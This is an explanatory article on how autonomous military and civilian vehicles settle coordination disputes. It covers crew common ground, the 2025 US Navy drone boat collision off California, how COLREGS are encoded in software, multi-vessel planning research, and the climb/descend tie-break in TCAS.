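# How autonomous military systems coordinate and settle disputes without human judgement

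## How human crews coordinate, and what machines lack

An autonomous platform is an uncrewed vehicle or weapon that chooses some of its own actions. Armed forces are buying them for use in the air, at sea and on land, and plan to send them out in groups that often mix machines from several manufacturers. Machines in a group can get in each other's way. Two boats may head for the same gap, or two drones may set off to photograph the same bridge and leave the next one unvisited. Machines on the same side are in a dispute when their plans, claims, beliefs or orders are incompatible. An enemy can provoke a dispute, for instance by jamming a radio, but is not a party to it.

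Crewed ships, aircraft and ground units have disputes like this all the time. They settle most of them so easily that it is hard to see how they do it, so it helps to look closely at one.

### Two ships and a radio

Two ships of the same navy might meet on crossing courses at night. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGS), the ship that has the other on her starboard (right-hand) side must give way, normally by turning to starboard. The other ship, the "stand-on" vessel, must keep her course and speed. If a cluster of fishing boats blocks the turn, the officer on the stand-on ship sees nothing happening and cannot tell how long to wait. A mariner writing in the Nautical Institute's *The Use of VHF in Collision Avoidance 2* (2005) described this problem, in which each bridge waits for the other and the delay makes matters worse.

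So the give-way officer calls the other ship on VHF, the short-range marine radio, to say that she cannot turn and to offer to slow down and pass behind. The other officer agrees. A companion note, the Nautical Institute's *The Use of VHF in Collision Avoidance 1*, accepts a call in these circumstances, though it describes simply slowing down as preferable. It advises both officers to confirm which ship they are talking to, by flashing light at night or by reading the name in daylight, and to keep watching until the ships are past and clear, whatever they have agreed.

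The two officers relied on more than the radio. They had learned the same rules, so they only had to discuss the exception. They knew what their commander wanted from the group that night, so they knew which ship could be delayed ten minutes with less harm to the plan. The stand-on officer could guess that something was preventing the turn. If the two had sailed together before, each knew how the other handled a ship. And if the first ship had then sped up, the second officer would have noticed the misunderstanding and called again.

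Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold mutually. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the idea from conversation to relay races, football coaching and road traffic. In their account, people have to work continually to maintain common ground. They prepare together, remind each other of things, pass on what a colleague missed, watch for signs that their understandings no longer match, and correct the mismatch. The paper also lists four ways people arrive at compatible actions: explicit agreement, such as the radio call; convention, such as COLREGS; precedent from earlier in the same activity; and salience, where the situation makes the next move obvious.

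Road traffic is the most encouraging of their cases for machine designers, because drivers who are strangers still coordinate at high speed through conventions and signals such as brake lights. Knowing each other evidently helps people coordinate but isn't necessary. But a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the usual expectations no longer hold, which requires the driver to recognise that they have become hard to predict.

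Military organisations deliberately cultivate informal coordination. The US Marine Corps doctrine manual *Command and Control* says commanders should explain the purpose behind a mission and leave subordinates to work out the details among themselves. The Corps' *Tactics* gives the flight leader and wingman as an example of such cooperation. *Command and Control* also recommends unofficial channels between people who know each other, as a backup to the formal ones. It argues that people with shared experience and a common outlook can understand each other while transmitting very little, which makes the organisation less vulnerable when communications fail. Machines that coordinate entirely through explicit messages stop coordinating when the messages stop, unless their designers have provided another method.

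### What a machine would have to hold instead

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, starts from the lack of all this in machines. Crewed systems benefit from intuition, training and communication, but autonomous systems "cannot rely on informal coordination", as CNAS (2025) put it when announcing the report. Somebody has to program their coordination in advance, and it has to work between machines from different vendors.

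Wallin also argues that military concepts of operation tend to assume that systems can occupy the same space without trouble. This was a fairly safe assumption with crews, because their training covered what the plan left out. Autonomous platforms can't fill those gaps unless a programme office asks and pays for that capability.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, observed that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to replace the familiarity that members of a long-standing team have with one another. Machines from different makers are in a similar position to a workforce of new arrivals. They doubted that procedures are enough, though. At an Army exercise, they watched a critical event appear on a display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander still telephoned one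 of his officers, because the display could not show him whether the officer had noticed the event.

A machine can also receive a message from another machine without acting on it correctly. An automatic acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived; the sending and receiving software may still define "holding position" differently.

*Progress and Prospects for Collaborative Tactical Behaviors* (Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff, 2004), by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists what a machine would have to represent to coordinate better. A vehicle acting alone must know about its surroundings, itself, the enemy, suitable tactics and its rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when force may be used and against what. To act with others, it must also know the state, capabilities and intent of its commanders, peers and subordinates.

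Intent is harder to supply than state or capabilities. A platform can broadcast its state, such as its position, remaining fuel and damage. Capabilities, such as how tightly a boat can turn, can be loaded into every machine's memory before departure if the manufacturers disclose them. To convey intent, a platform can transmit its planned route, but the plan goes out of date once contact drops, and a route does not show which parts of it the platform would give up if asked. Intent also exists at several levels. Albus, Barbera and colleagues (2006), in *Collaborative Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Ground and Air Vehicles*, dealt with company, platoon, section and single vehicle, and noted that uncrewed vehicles must collaborate with crewed ones at each level. Their NIST work proposed an architecture for holding such knowledge and updating it in real time, but that does not show that vehicles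 from two competing firms would draw the same conclusions from it.

In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the understandings that people have with each other. Current AI handles language and context far better than the software of that time, but their requirements for a team member, human or machine, still apply. It has to be predictable, open to redirection, and able to signal that it is dropping out.

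Much of what Wallin wants is called interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to exchange information, understand it the same way and act together on it. Some definitions leave out joint action. *Meaning of Interoperability for LunaNet* (2023), a conference paper on a planned communications network for the Moon, requires only agreement on the format of data, its meaning and the context of the exchange. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguished technical interoperability between systems from operational interoperability between organisations, and counted training, testing and certification as part of the latter.

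Even the technical part of coordination has been difficult. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) described drones that only their own manufacturer's control station could fly, and a data link that was meant to be a common standard for many suppliers but existed in four versions. No two manufacturers had yet demonstrated that their equipment worked together. *Insights for the Third Offset*, a report from the US military research organisation CNA, later warned that autonomous systems could make the Pentagon's interoperability problems worse.

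That data link was an interface standard, a rule for how machines exchange messages. Wallin argues that autonomous platforms also need behavioural standards, which are rules for how machines act towards each other in a shared space, such as who gives way. For ships, COLREGS are a behavioural standard, while the VHF radio conforms to an interface standard. Even a perfect radio would have been little use to two officers who had learned different rules of the road.

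### Four kinds of dispute

Disputes between machines on the same side can concern four different things:

- Space: two drone boats plan to pass through the same narrow channel at the same moment.
- Tasks: two aircraft both set off to search one valley, and the valley beside it goes unsearched.
- What is true: one drone's software classifies a vehicle as hostile and another's classifies it as friendly, the case with which Wallin opens his report.
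- Whose order counts: a ground vehicle receives an instruction to wait from the unit it is supporting and an instruction to advance from its own headquarters.

Different kinds of dispute may need different remedies. When two boats want the same channel, either could go first, and the danger is that both go or both wait. A tie-break rule set in advance solves this by picking one party when both have an equal claim. The rule can be arbitrary, such as letting the boat with the lower serial number go first. Much of this work falls under deconfliction, which means keeping friendly movements and fires from interfering with each other by separating them in space, time or task. Stottler Henke (2025), a software company that has worked on coordination for NASA's planned lunar base, ranks deconfliction as the least demanding level of interaction between autonomous systems, below active cooperation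 and helping another system recover from a fault.

Tasks are a little more complicated because one aircraft may be better placed than the other, and sending the wrong one usually wastes the group's effort.

A tie-break rule, such as deferring to the drone with the lower serial number, cannot reliably settle a disagreement about facts. Each system keeps a track of every object it has detected, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and identity. If two drones' tracks of the same vehicle differ on whether it is friendly or hostile, the rule will produce a decision, but serial numbers have no bearing on which track is correct. Settling the dispute well takes better evidence or a rule about which mistake is worse.

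Conflicting orders raise a question of authority that more sensor data will not resolve, so somebody has to rank the sources of orders before the mission starts. A real incident can also involve more than one kind of dispute. If two systems mistake one object for two and hold a separate track for each, both may send a drone to inspect it. The factual error then leads to a dispute over tasks and, as the drones converge, over space.

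### Why there may be no one to ask

All four could be referred to a person. This will sometimes work, and is probably the best arrangement when it does, but there are three obstacles.

Speed is the simplest reason a human operator may be unable to settle a conflict between machines. Two small drones 300 metres apart, flying head-on at 30 metres per second each, meet in five seconds. An operator would have to notice the problem, work out what each drone was doing, choose a response, and send a command within that time.

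Jamming can cut the operator off altogether. Daniels, in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Wallin adds that flying back into radio range may take too long, and that without a link operators may never learn that there was a risk of friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces).

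The Marine Corps rule of thumb is that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinates, and fewer when events move fast. The future concepts that Wallin discusses involve hundreds or even thousands of autonomous systems. Seven platforms form 21 pairs that could come into dispute, and 1,000 form 499,500. Most of those pairs will never meet, but no operator can know in advance which will. At seven per supervisor, 1,000 platforms would need 143 people at the lowest level and three more layers above them. A dispute between machines in different branches would have to go up to a shared superior, and the decision would have to come back down. According to Marine doctrine, every added layer slows the flow of information.

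The doctrine's ratio applies to human subordinates, and software may let one operator direct more vehicles than that. Orchestration software turns a person's instruction into compatible tasks for many vehicles. This reduces the number of disputes that reach the operator, but neither the software nor the operator can reach a vehicle whose communications are jammed.

When a vehicle loses contact or cannot reach agreement, it follows its default, or fallback, behaviour, which might be to hover, return to base, or carry on with its last instruction. Each of these can be reasonable on its own, but they can conflict if, for example, one drone's route home passes through the spot where another is hovering. Fallback behaviours therefore need checking in combination as well as individually.

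*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the general difficulty most forcefully. The group argues that fast decisions and lost communications make autonomy necessary, but also rule out a human fail-safe.

### Human coordination fails too

Human crews do not always understand each other, so machines should not be measured against crews that do. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* reports a significant number of collisions in which one or both crews had been using VHF radio to try to avoid the collision. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore adopted the phrase "VHF assisted" collisions for these. In one case it investigated, two ships agreed by radio on an avoiding action that led to the collision. The authority concluded that following the regulations works better than talking on the basis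 of scanty information. In a near miss published by CHIRP, a British charity that collects safety reports, two ships agreed to pass starboard to starboard, but one of them then manoeuvred erratically.

These reports do not establish how useful the radio is, because investigators study collisions and nobody counts the crossings that a short call made safe. Crews may also use the radio mainly when things have already gone wrong. But the reports do show that an informal agreement can override a sound rule and leave both parties worse off.

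People also misapply the rules they know. Professional Mariner's *VHF use under COLREGS* explains that US inland rules let ships arrange a passing by radio, while the international rules do not mention VHF. In Ambrose Channel, the approach to New York, the boundary between the two sets of rules crosses the channel at buoys 5 and 6, so ships that meet at buoys 1 and 2 are under the international rules. Mariners get wrong which set applies. A machine with an accurate position would apply the right set every time, even at the end of a long night, and two machines with the same rule and the same picture of the situation would need little further communication.

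This is a serious argument for machines, and it may be decisive for some disputes over space. Its reach depends on both machines having the same rule, which Wallin doubts when different firms build them, and on the rule fitting the situation, which it did not when there were fishing boats to starboard. Designers can add a rule for that case and for others they foresee, but a crew can deal with a case that nobody foresaw.

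The argument also depends on the machine's behaviour coming from a rule that somebody wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that engineers train machine-learning models rather than program them, and that these models can perform worse without warning in conditions unlike their training data. A platform steered by a learned model may be hard for its own makers to predict, and even harder for a nearby machine from another firm.

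## The drone boat collision off California in 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off the coast of California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat, from a rival manufacturer, ran into it and over it. This was a very simple dispute over space, since one of the boats was not moving.

### What the video shows and what it leaves open

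Reuters first reported the collision on 20 August 2025 and released footage of it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the clip. A black boat approaches a stationary grey boat from starboard at high speed, hits a wave, rides up and crosses the grey boat's foredeck. It then appears to continue on its course. Two of Reuters' sources verified the footage. The landscape matched terrain imagery, and one boat's shape and marking, GARC-096, matched file pictures of the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies.

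Which company made which boat is a little less certain. Reuters named the makers as BlackSea and Saronic but did not say whose boat had stalled. The Maritime Executive judged by eye that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a BlackSea GARC. The Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters.

The footage does not show why the grey boat stopped or why the black one kept going. Reuters spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme, but its account of the cause comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge. That person blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

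This is plausible given how such boats are built. Onboard systems control the engine and steering, while software from another firm may decide where the boat should go. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file on the GARC, teams are developing both government and industry autonomy software for the boat. If the connection between that software and the onboard systems fails, the onboard systems can only follow their fallback behaviour. If one boat stopped in the path of another that was still following its last command, the result would match what the video shows.

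Several other faults would also explain the collision. The black boat's sensors may have missed a low hull among waves, or its software may have detected the hull and predicted that it would move away. The staff may have turned off collision avoidance. It is not publicly known which boat had the communication breakdown, or whether anyone tried to stop the second boat.

### The towing accident and the paused contract

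DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports an accident a few weeks earlier, on 23 June. A support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it. The operator was rescued from the water and declined medical attention. A spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said that a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

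NAVWAR did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or from a malfunction. The Maritime Executive later wrote that a human participant had sent it, which goes further than the official statement. NAVWAR also declined to confirm the type of vessel. Reuters identified it as a BlackSea boat, citing four unnamed people.

Whoever or whatever sent the command, the vessel acted on it while under tow. A person at the controls would have known not to open the throttle then, but software needs an explicit rule, such as refusing engine commands until a person confirms that the tow line is off.

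Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that after the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. L3Harris was one of the companies whose software controlled some of the vessels, but Reuters did not report that it was controlling either of the two that collided. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product and referred questions about the contract to DIU, which declined to comment.

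Reuters did not name the product either. L3Harris (2024) had announced that DIU had chosen the company to prototype a command-and-control system for hundreds or thousands of autonomous vehicles. Munoz (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, reported that the current phase of that work was under contract only through August 2025. If this was the paused contract, the phase was due to end around the time of the pause anyway, so the pause is weak evidence about who was at fault.

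### What has happened since

No official finding on the cause of the July collision appears to be public. The Navy has been more open about some accidents with crews on board. After two Navy landing craft collided head-on at night, Task & Purpose reported that investigators described poor communication and confusion before the impact. The admiral commanding Fleet Forces endorsed all 42 of the investigation's recommendations.

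The clearest change in practice came after the towing accident, when NAVWAR said that everyone in the activity held a safety stand-down (a halt to work to review safety) and that it was adding safety procedures. The collision happened the next month, but this does not prove that the new procedures failed, because they may have dealt only with towing.

Larger changes have been organisational. In August 2026 the Navy put its robotic and autonomous systems under a single manager who reports directly to its leadership. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) cited years of fragmented requirements, dispersed accountability and slow delivery as the reason. Navy Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026) reported that Gassler, who had been running the portfolio, lost the post after eight months. Gassler had promised the Senate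 that uncrewed vessels would go through the same cycle of maintenance, training and certification as the rest of the fleet. Certification would be a good time to test whether a boat keeps clear of another that has broken down, if the Navy decides to certify that.

Both types of boat have since gone well beyond trials. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that Corsairs took part in a strike on an Iranian naval base in the summer of 2026 and a GARC helped sink a retired warship that July.

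### Two collisions in 2024

In an earlier accident, in August 2024, an autonomous vessel collided with a rowing boat in Baltimore. The US Coast Guard found that somebody had switched off the vessel's collision avoidance for a test. Avoiding a collision then depended entirely on whoever was supervising the vessel and on the rowers, who in most rowing boats face backwards.

The Baltimore incident is a useful comparison, although it was not a dispute between machines. The contributing factor was a decision to run a test with the collision-avoidance software off, so better software would not have helped. Engineers may have good reasons to disable a safety function that interferes with their measurements, but someone then has to do its job and have the authority to stop the vessel. The software could also have been off in California, and video of a boat failing to turn would look the same whether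 the software was off or had failed.

On 10 August 2024, an autonomous vessel collided with a 45-foot pleasure craft off Monroe, Michigan. NOAA (2024), the US ocean and weather agency, recorded that the vessel was one of its own, a SeaTrac, and that the two boats were still joined when they were towed ashore. The Coast Guard asked about the vessel's operations, characteristics, lighting and collision avoidance system. Answers to the same questions about the California boats would resolve most of what remains unclear from the footage.

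### The rules for two vessels

COLREGS cover three ways in which two power-driven vessels can meet at a risk of collision.

An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the vessel it is overtaking. Under Rule 13, in the text published by Maritime SA, a vessel is overtaking when it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam, the line straight out from her side. The duty lasts until the overtaking vessel is finally past and clear, even if the angle between the two changes.

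When two vessels meet head-on, neither has priority. Rule 14, which Portreath Harbour reproduces, requires each to turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side.

The two navy ships at night are an example of crossing, where the ship that has the other on her starboard side gives way and the other keeps her course and speed. The UK Supreme Court called the crossing rules "of cardinal importance to the safety of navigation" in a case about whether they still apply when one ship is leaving a narrow channel and another is preparing to enter it. Even when both vessels have professional crews, a court may have to decide which rule applies.

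Two autonomous boats could classify the same encounter differently, one as overtaking and the other as crossing. Suppose a faster boat approaches another from behind and to the right, close to the 22.5-degree line. The faster boat must keep clear if it is overtaking, but if it is crossing, the boat in front must keep clear because it has the faster boat on its starboard side. A small difference in measured bearing could lead each boat's software to assign that duty to the other boat. Under Rule 13, a vessel in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. The boats can apply that rule only if their software estimates its own measurement error and treats a borderline bearing as doubt.

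Turning the rules into code also means choosing numbers that the rules do not contain. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that COLREGS were written for people and that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard quantitative definition. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) expresses the give-way duty as a logical formula. If an encounter persists, the vessel must carry out the right manoeuvre within a time t<sub>m</sub>, which the programmer has to set, and remove the risk of collision within twice that time. A stand-on boat that had the other maker's value of t<sub>m</sub> could use it to decide when to stop waiting. Without that value, the boat is like a human officer who sees the other vessel taking no action and has to judge how long to wait.

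A vessel can follow the encounter rules exactly and still be at fault, because Rule 2 also applies. According to the text reproduced in Nautical Know How's *Rule 2*, nothing in the regulations excuses a vessel, her owner, master or crew from neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. They must also take account of all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, and these may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

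That standard is sensible for a profession with a shared body of practice, but for a programmer it roughly means doing whatever a competent mariner would have done, with no list of what that includes.

### Three boats

The pairwise rules can contradict each other when there is a third vessel. Suppose boat A is heading north at 5 metres per second. Boat C is 300 metres ahead of A and 300 metres to A's right, heading west at the same speed, so A and C will collide in 60 seconds. Boat B, 60 metres behind A and 40 metres to A's right, is overtaking at 8 metres per second and will draw level with A in 20 seconds.

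Because B is overtaking, A must keep its course and speed. Because C is on A's starboard side, A must also give way to C, normally by turning to starboard and passing behind it. If A holds its course, it hits C, but turning to starboard would break the first rule and steer A into B's path.

C is also on B's starboard side, and if no boat changes course or speed, B and C will pass only about 30 metres apart. B should therefore probably turn to starboard as well. If A and B turned together, both could pass behind C, but neither can rely on the other to turn at the right time.

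A person at the helm of A would probably slow down. This breaks A's duty to B to hold its speed, but once B is alongside and drawing ahead, it does B no harm, and it lets C pass in front. If B had been directly behind A, slowing down could have caused B to hit A from behind. Which duty A can most safely break depends on where the other boats are, and the rules for two-vessel encounters do not rank the duties.

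Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) start from this kind of encounter in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. They read Rule 2 of COLREGS as putting collision avoidance above strict compliance with the encounter rules, without specifying which of those rules a vessel should break when they conflict. The question is becoming more pressing for civilian shipping because, they report, an international code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to comply with COLREGS.

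The paper's solution is to have a regulator rank only the concerns it is prepared to rank. Avoiding collision might come first, with two lesser duties below it that are not ranked against each other. One plan is then at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse, it does better on something more important. This leaves some plans incomparable. The paper illustrates this with two robots meeting in a narrow corridor. One robot can stay inside its marked area and pass too close, or leave the area and pass at a proper distance. If the regulator has not ranked keeping a proper distance against staying inside the area, neither plan is better than the other, although both are better than colliding.

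The boats then look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no boat can do better under this ranking by changing only its own plan. A manufacturer can add private preferences, such as saving fuel, ranked below the legal ones. Lercher and colleagues prove that these additions can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so a company cannot make an unlawful outcome acceptable by adjusting its own settings. They also give two procedures that let boats reach an equilibrium without disclosing their private preferences.

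They tested the method on seven encounters, each with two to four vessels. For every rule that a vessel broke in the chosen equilibria, the method could certify either that a conflicting duty of higher or incomparable priority had forced the violation or that no available action would have satisfied the rule. Using only public information, it also identified any vessel that departed from its part of the solution, which would have been useful to investigators in California. Seven encounters is a small sample, though, and the method requires all the boats to use the same legal guideline. Rival makers will not adopt a shared guideline unless someone requires them to.

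### A trial on the water

Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, tested a method that needs less agreement in advance. Each vessel runs its own planner, and the vessels don't exchange plans. Each needs the others' positions and velocities, and estimates where they are going by assuming constant velocity.

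The planner then generates many possible control sequences, for its own vessel and its neighbours together, and simulates where each would lead. Each sequence gets a penalty score, S, which is higher if the sequence breaks a traffic rule. The planner averages the sequences, weighting each in proportion to exp(−(S − S<sub>min</sub>)/λ), where S<sub>min</sub> is the lowest penalty it found and λ controls how much more weight the sequences with the lowest penalties get. It carries out only the first step of the result, then repeats the process, which it did ten times a second in the outdoor trial. This lets a vessel drop a plan to cross first once it becomes clear that the other will not yield.

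In 780 randomised simulations on maps of Amsterdam's canals, with two or four vessels, every vessel reached its goal without a collision or a deadlock. In outdoor tests, two scaled prototypes completed twenty head-on and crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation.

These results are good, but twenty encounters is a small sample. If the encounters were independent and alike, twenty successes in a row would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of almost one in seven. For the 780 simulations, the equivalent figure is about one in 260, which applies only to situations like those simulated.

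The two research groups also disagree about how software should treat rules. Trevisan and colleagues assign each violation a numerical penalty, so that the planner can weigh compliance against progress when no compliant manoeuvre exists. Lercher and colleagues object to combining everything into one score, because this hides which objectives take priority and changing a single weight can alter the behaviour in ways hard to predict and audit. Penalties may well be more practical for a canal boat that has to keep moving in tight spaces, but an explicit ranking seems better for boats from rival firms, which have to anticipate each other's movements and whose decisions have to be explainable after an accident.

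Aircraft have another option, which is to exchange avoidance manoeuvres directly so that the two do not choose the same one.

### What a crew would have done about a stalled boat

The California collision involved two boats and a simple question of priority, but the crossing rule alone gives the wrong answer. The black boat came from the grey boat's starboard side, so under that rule the grey boat would have had to give way while the black boat held its course and speed. A drifting boat still counts as under way, so software that considered only the angles could make the grey boat responsible for giving way even though it was unable to move. There is no evidence that the black boat's software did this, but a designer would have to prevent it.

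The grey boat was "not under command", the COLREGS term for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of some exceptional circumstance. Other power-driven vessels must keep out of the way of such a vessel, which signals its condition with two black balls by day or two red lights at night. Boats under 12 metres are exempt from showing these signals, and a GARC is less than half that length. Small drone boats can therefore comply with the regulations while giving no visible sign that they have broken down.

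The lack of a signal would hardly have mattered if the boats had had people on board. The crew of the stalled boat would have radioed the others, or waved if the radio was dead. The helmsman of the approaching boat would have seen a boat sitting still with no wake in the middle of an exercise and, following the ordinary practice of seamen, gone around it without working out which rule applied. There was probably time to do so. At 22 knots, the speed at which a GARC achieves its advertised range according to Military Times, a boat takes about 27 seconds to cover 300 metres.

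To warn other boats without a crew, the stalled boat would have had to detect its own failure and announce it through equipment that still worked, such as a separate transmitter with its own battery. A rival's software would also have had to interpret the announcement as intended. A message that the boat was stationary would be ambiguous, because a stationary boat might be waiting and about to move.

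The moving boat could not safely have relied on such a message, since a disabled boat may send nothing. It would have needed sensors able to detect a low hull in waves, and a rule to keep well clear of anything whose behaviour it could not explain. Its collision avoidance would have had to keep working if it lost its connection to the external autonomy software. It would also have needed to stop assuming that the other boat would cooperate. A planner like that of Trevisan and colleagues predicts how a neighbouring boat will respond, which helps in a narrow canal, but its predictions could be wrong for a boat with a dead engine. Their outdoor trial consisted of head-on and crossing encounters, so it did not test this.

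As a further safeguard, when one boat broke down, the people running the test could have stopped every other boat nearby until they understood the fault, if they had a stop command that worked on both makers' boats.

A human crew might not have avoided the collision either. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command reported that the collision was avoidable and that the bridge team had failed to navigate safely past the other vessel. But that team had been trained to recognise the danger, even though it failed to use its training, while an autonomous boat has no equivalent training to use if its designers left out the case of a stalled boat nearby.

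## Automatic collision avoidance between aircraft

The drone boats off California had no agreed way to tell each other which way they would turn, whereas large airliners have had a system for coordinating their avoidance manoeuvres since the early 1990s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II, or ACAS II in international rules) works out an escape manoeuvre for each of two aircraft and makes sure the two are compatible. Pilots fly the manoeuvres, but the computers determine, without human input, which aircraft climbs and which descends.

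An FAA (US aviation regulator) guide traces the system back to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Engineers first tried designs that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, but these proved impractical, partly because the two aircraft must agree on complementary manoeuvres, which requires a reliable radio link. After another collision, over Cerritos in California in 1986, Congress made the system compulsory for larger airliners.

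### From detection to a climb or descent

TCAS sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. The replies give each aircraft's distance, its rough direction and usually its altitude. According to FAA slides from 2024, the system repeats its calculations every second and can process up to 30 aircraft within about 14 nautical miles.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) measures the risk of collision mainly by tau, the time left until two aircraft are closest. Tau is roughly 3,600 × r/v seconds, where r is the distance between them in nautical miles and v is their closing speed in knots. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew of traffic when tau falls to 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. For two airliners closing at 900 knots, those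 times correspond to 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. TCAS also uses a fixed distance threshold to catch aircraft that drift together so slowly that tau stays high. In either case, the aircraft must be close in altitude or about to be.

TCAS then chooses whether to tell the pilot to climb or descend. It projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and simulates its own aircraft climbing and descending, assuming that the pilot will react within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. It normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. But if that direction would take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, TCAS chooses the opposite direction, provided that this still gives a set margin (600 feet at these altitudes). It then picks the gentlest instruction that achieves the margin.

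The system never tells a pilot to turn, because its measurement of direction is too inaccurate. CAAB's *ANO10 Volume IV* (2024), Bangladesh's version of the international standard, allows a typical bearing error of 10 degrees, which it says is not accurate enough for horizontal avoidance. At a distance of 8.75 nautical miles, 10 degrees is an error of about 1.5 nautical miles. Using only vertical manoeuvres makes coordination simpler, because the two computers only have to settle which aircraft goes up and which goes down.

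Each computer sends its choice to the other aircraft once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. The message is a restriction, so a computer that selects a climb sends an instruction not to climb. In most encounters, one computer detects the threat slightly before the other, so the second has already received a restriction when it makes its selection. With a few exceptions, it selects the direction opposite to the first aircraft's.

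### When both aircraft choose to climb

Occasionally both computers detect the threat in the same second, before either has received a message, and both select a climb. The international standard resolves this with a tie-break based on the 24-bit address that identifies each aircraft's transponder. When a system receives a restriction that is incompatible with its current advisory, CAAB requires it to change direction "if own aircraft address is higher in value than that of the threat".

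Suppose two airliners are flying head-on at the same altitude, aircraft A with the address 3,000,000 and aircraft B with the address 9,000,000. Both computers advise a climb, and each sends the other a message not to climb. Each computer then compares the two addresses. A's is lower, so its computer continues to advise a climb, while B's computer changes its advisory to a descent and sends A a new message not to descend. A is already climbing, so the messages now agree.

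If both crews respond as TCAS assumes, each aircraft will have moved about 700 feet in opposite directions by the closest approach, leaving them about 1,400 feet apart. If both climbed at the same rate instead, the separation would be zero.

The address also determines which aircraft can change the plan later. If the first choice gives too little separation, for instance because one aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly, the current version of TCAS lets the aircraft with the lower address reverse both advisories, and the other aircraft can only follow. The standard permits each system only one such reversal per encounter, so the crews cannot receive an endless series of contradictory instructions.

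Like a rule based on boats' serial numbers, this one is arbitrary: nothing about a high address makes an aircraft better suited to descending.

### Why identical machines get stuck

Two ships meeting head-on can follow the same instruction, because they pass safely if both turn to starboard. Two aircraft avoiding each other vertically must do different things, but identical software with identical information will make the same choice on both. Programming each aircraft to reverse its choice whenever the two match doesn't help, because both would switch from climbing to descending, match again, and switch back for as long as the encounter lasted.

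Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of driverless cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. Their simplest model has two identical robots standing between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. If both robots run the same fixed program and start from the same position, both will go to the same bay. No program that chooses based only on the robot's situation can avoid this.

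Designers usually avoid deadlock by giving each machine a distinguishing feature in advance, such as an aircraft's address. Qi and colleagues object that a fixed priority fails when a machine meets another that does not follow the same rule. Random disturbances can also break a deadlock, but they are not guaranteed to do so and may make a vehicle move unsafely.

Their alternative gives each robot a number, which they call its opinion. A positive number means the left bay and a negative one the right bay. In the charging example, the first robot's opinion z<sub>1</sub> changes at the rate

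−3z<sub>1</sub> + 3 tanh(3(z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>)),

and the second robot follows the same equation with z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> swapped. Tanh is a function whose value always stays between −1 and 1. The first term pulls each opinion back towards zero, while the second pushes it away from the other robot's.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows why this works. The difference between the two opinions, d, changes at the rate −3d + 6 tanh(3d), which is about 15d when d is small. A tiny difference therefore grows exponentially, and a difference of one millionth becomes large enough to decide the outcome in about one unit of the model's time. The difference levels off when one opinion is near 1 and the other near −1, and the robots then go to different bays.

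If the two opinions were exactly equal, they would stay equal and both robots would choose the same bay. This hardly matters in practice, because real machines never have perfectly matching sensors or positions. The method still needs a difference between the robots, but it amplifies whatever difference exists, so nobody has to assign one beforehand.

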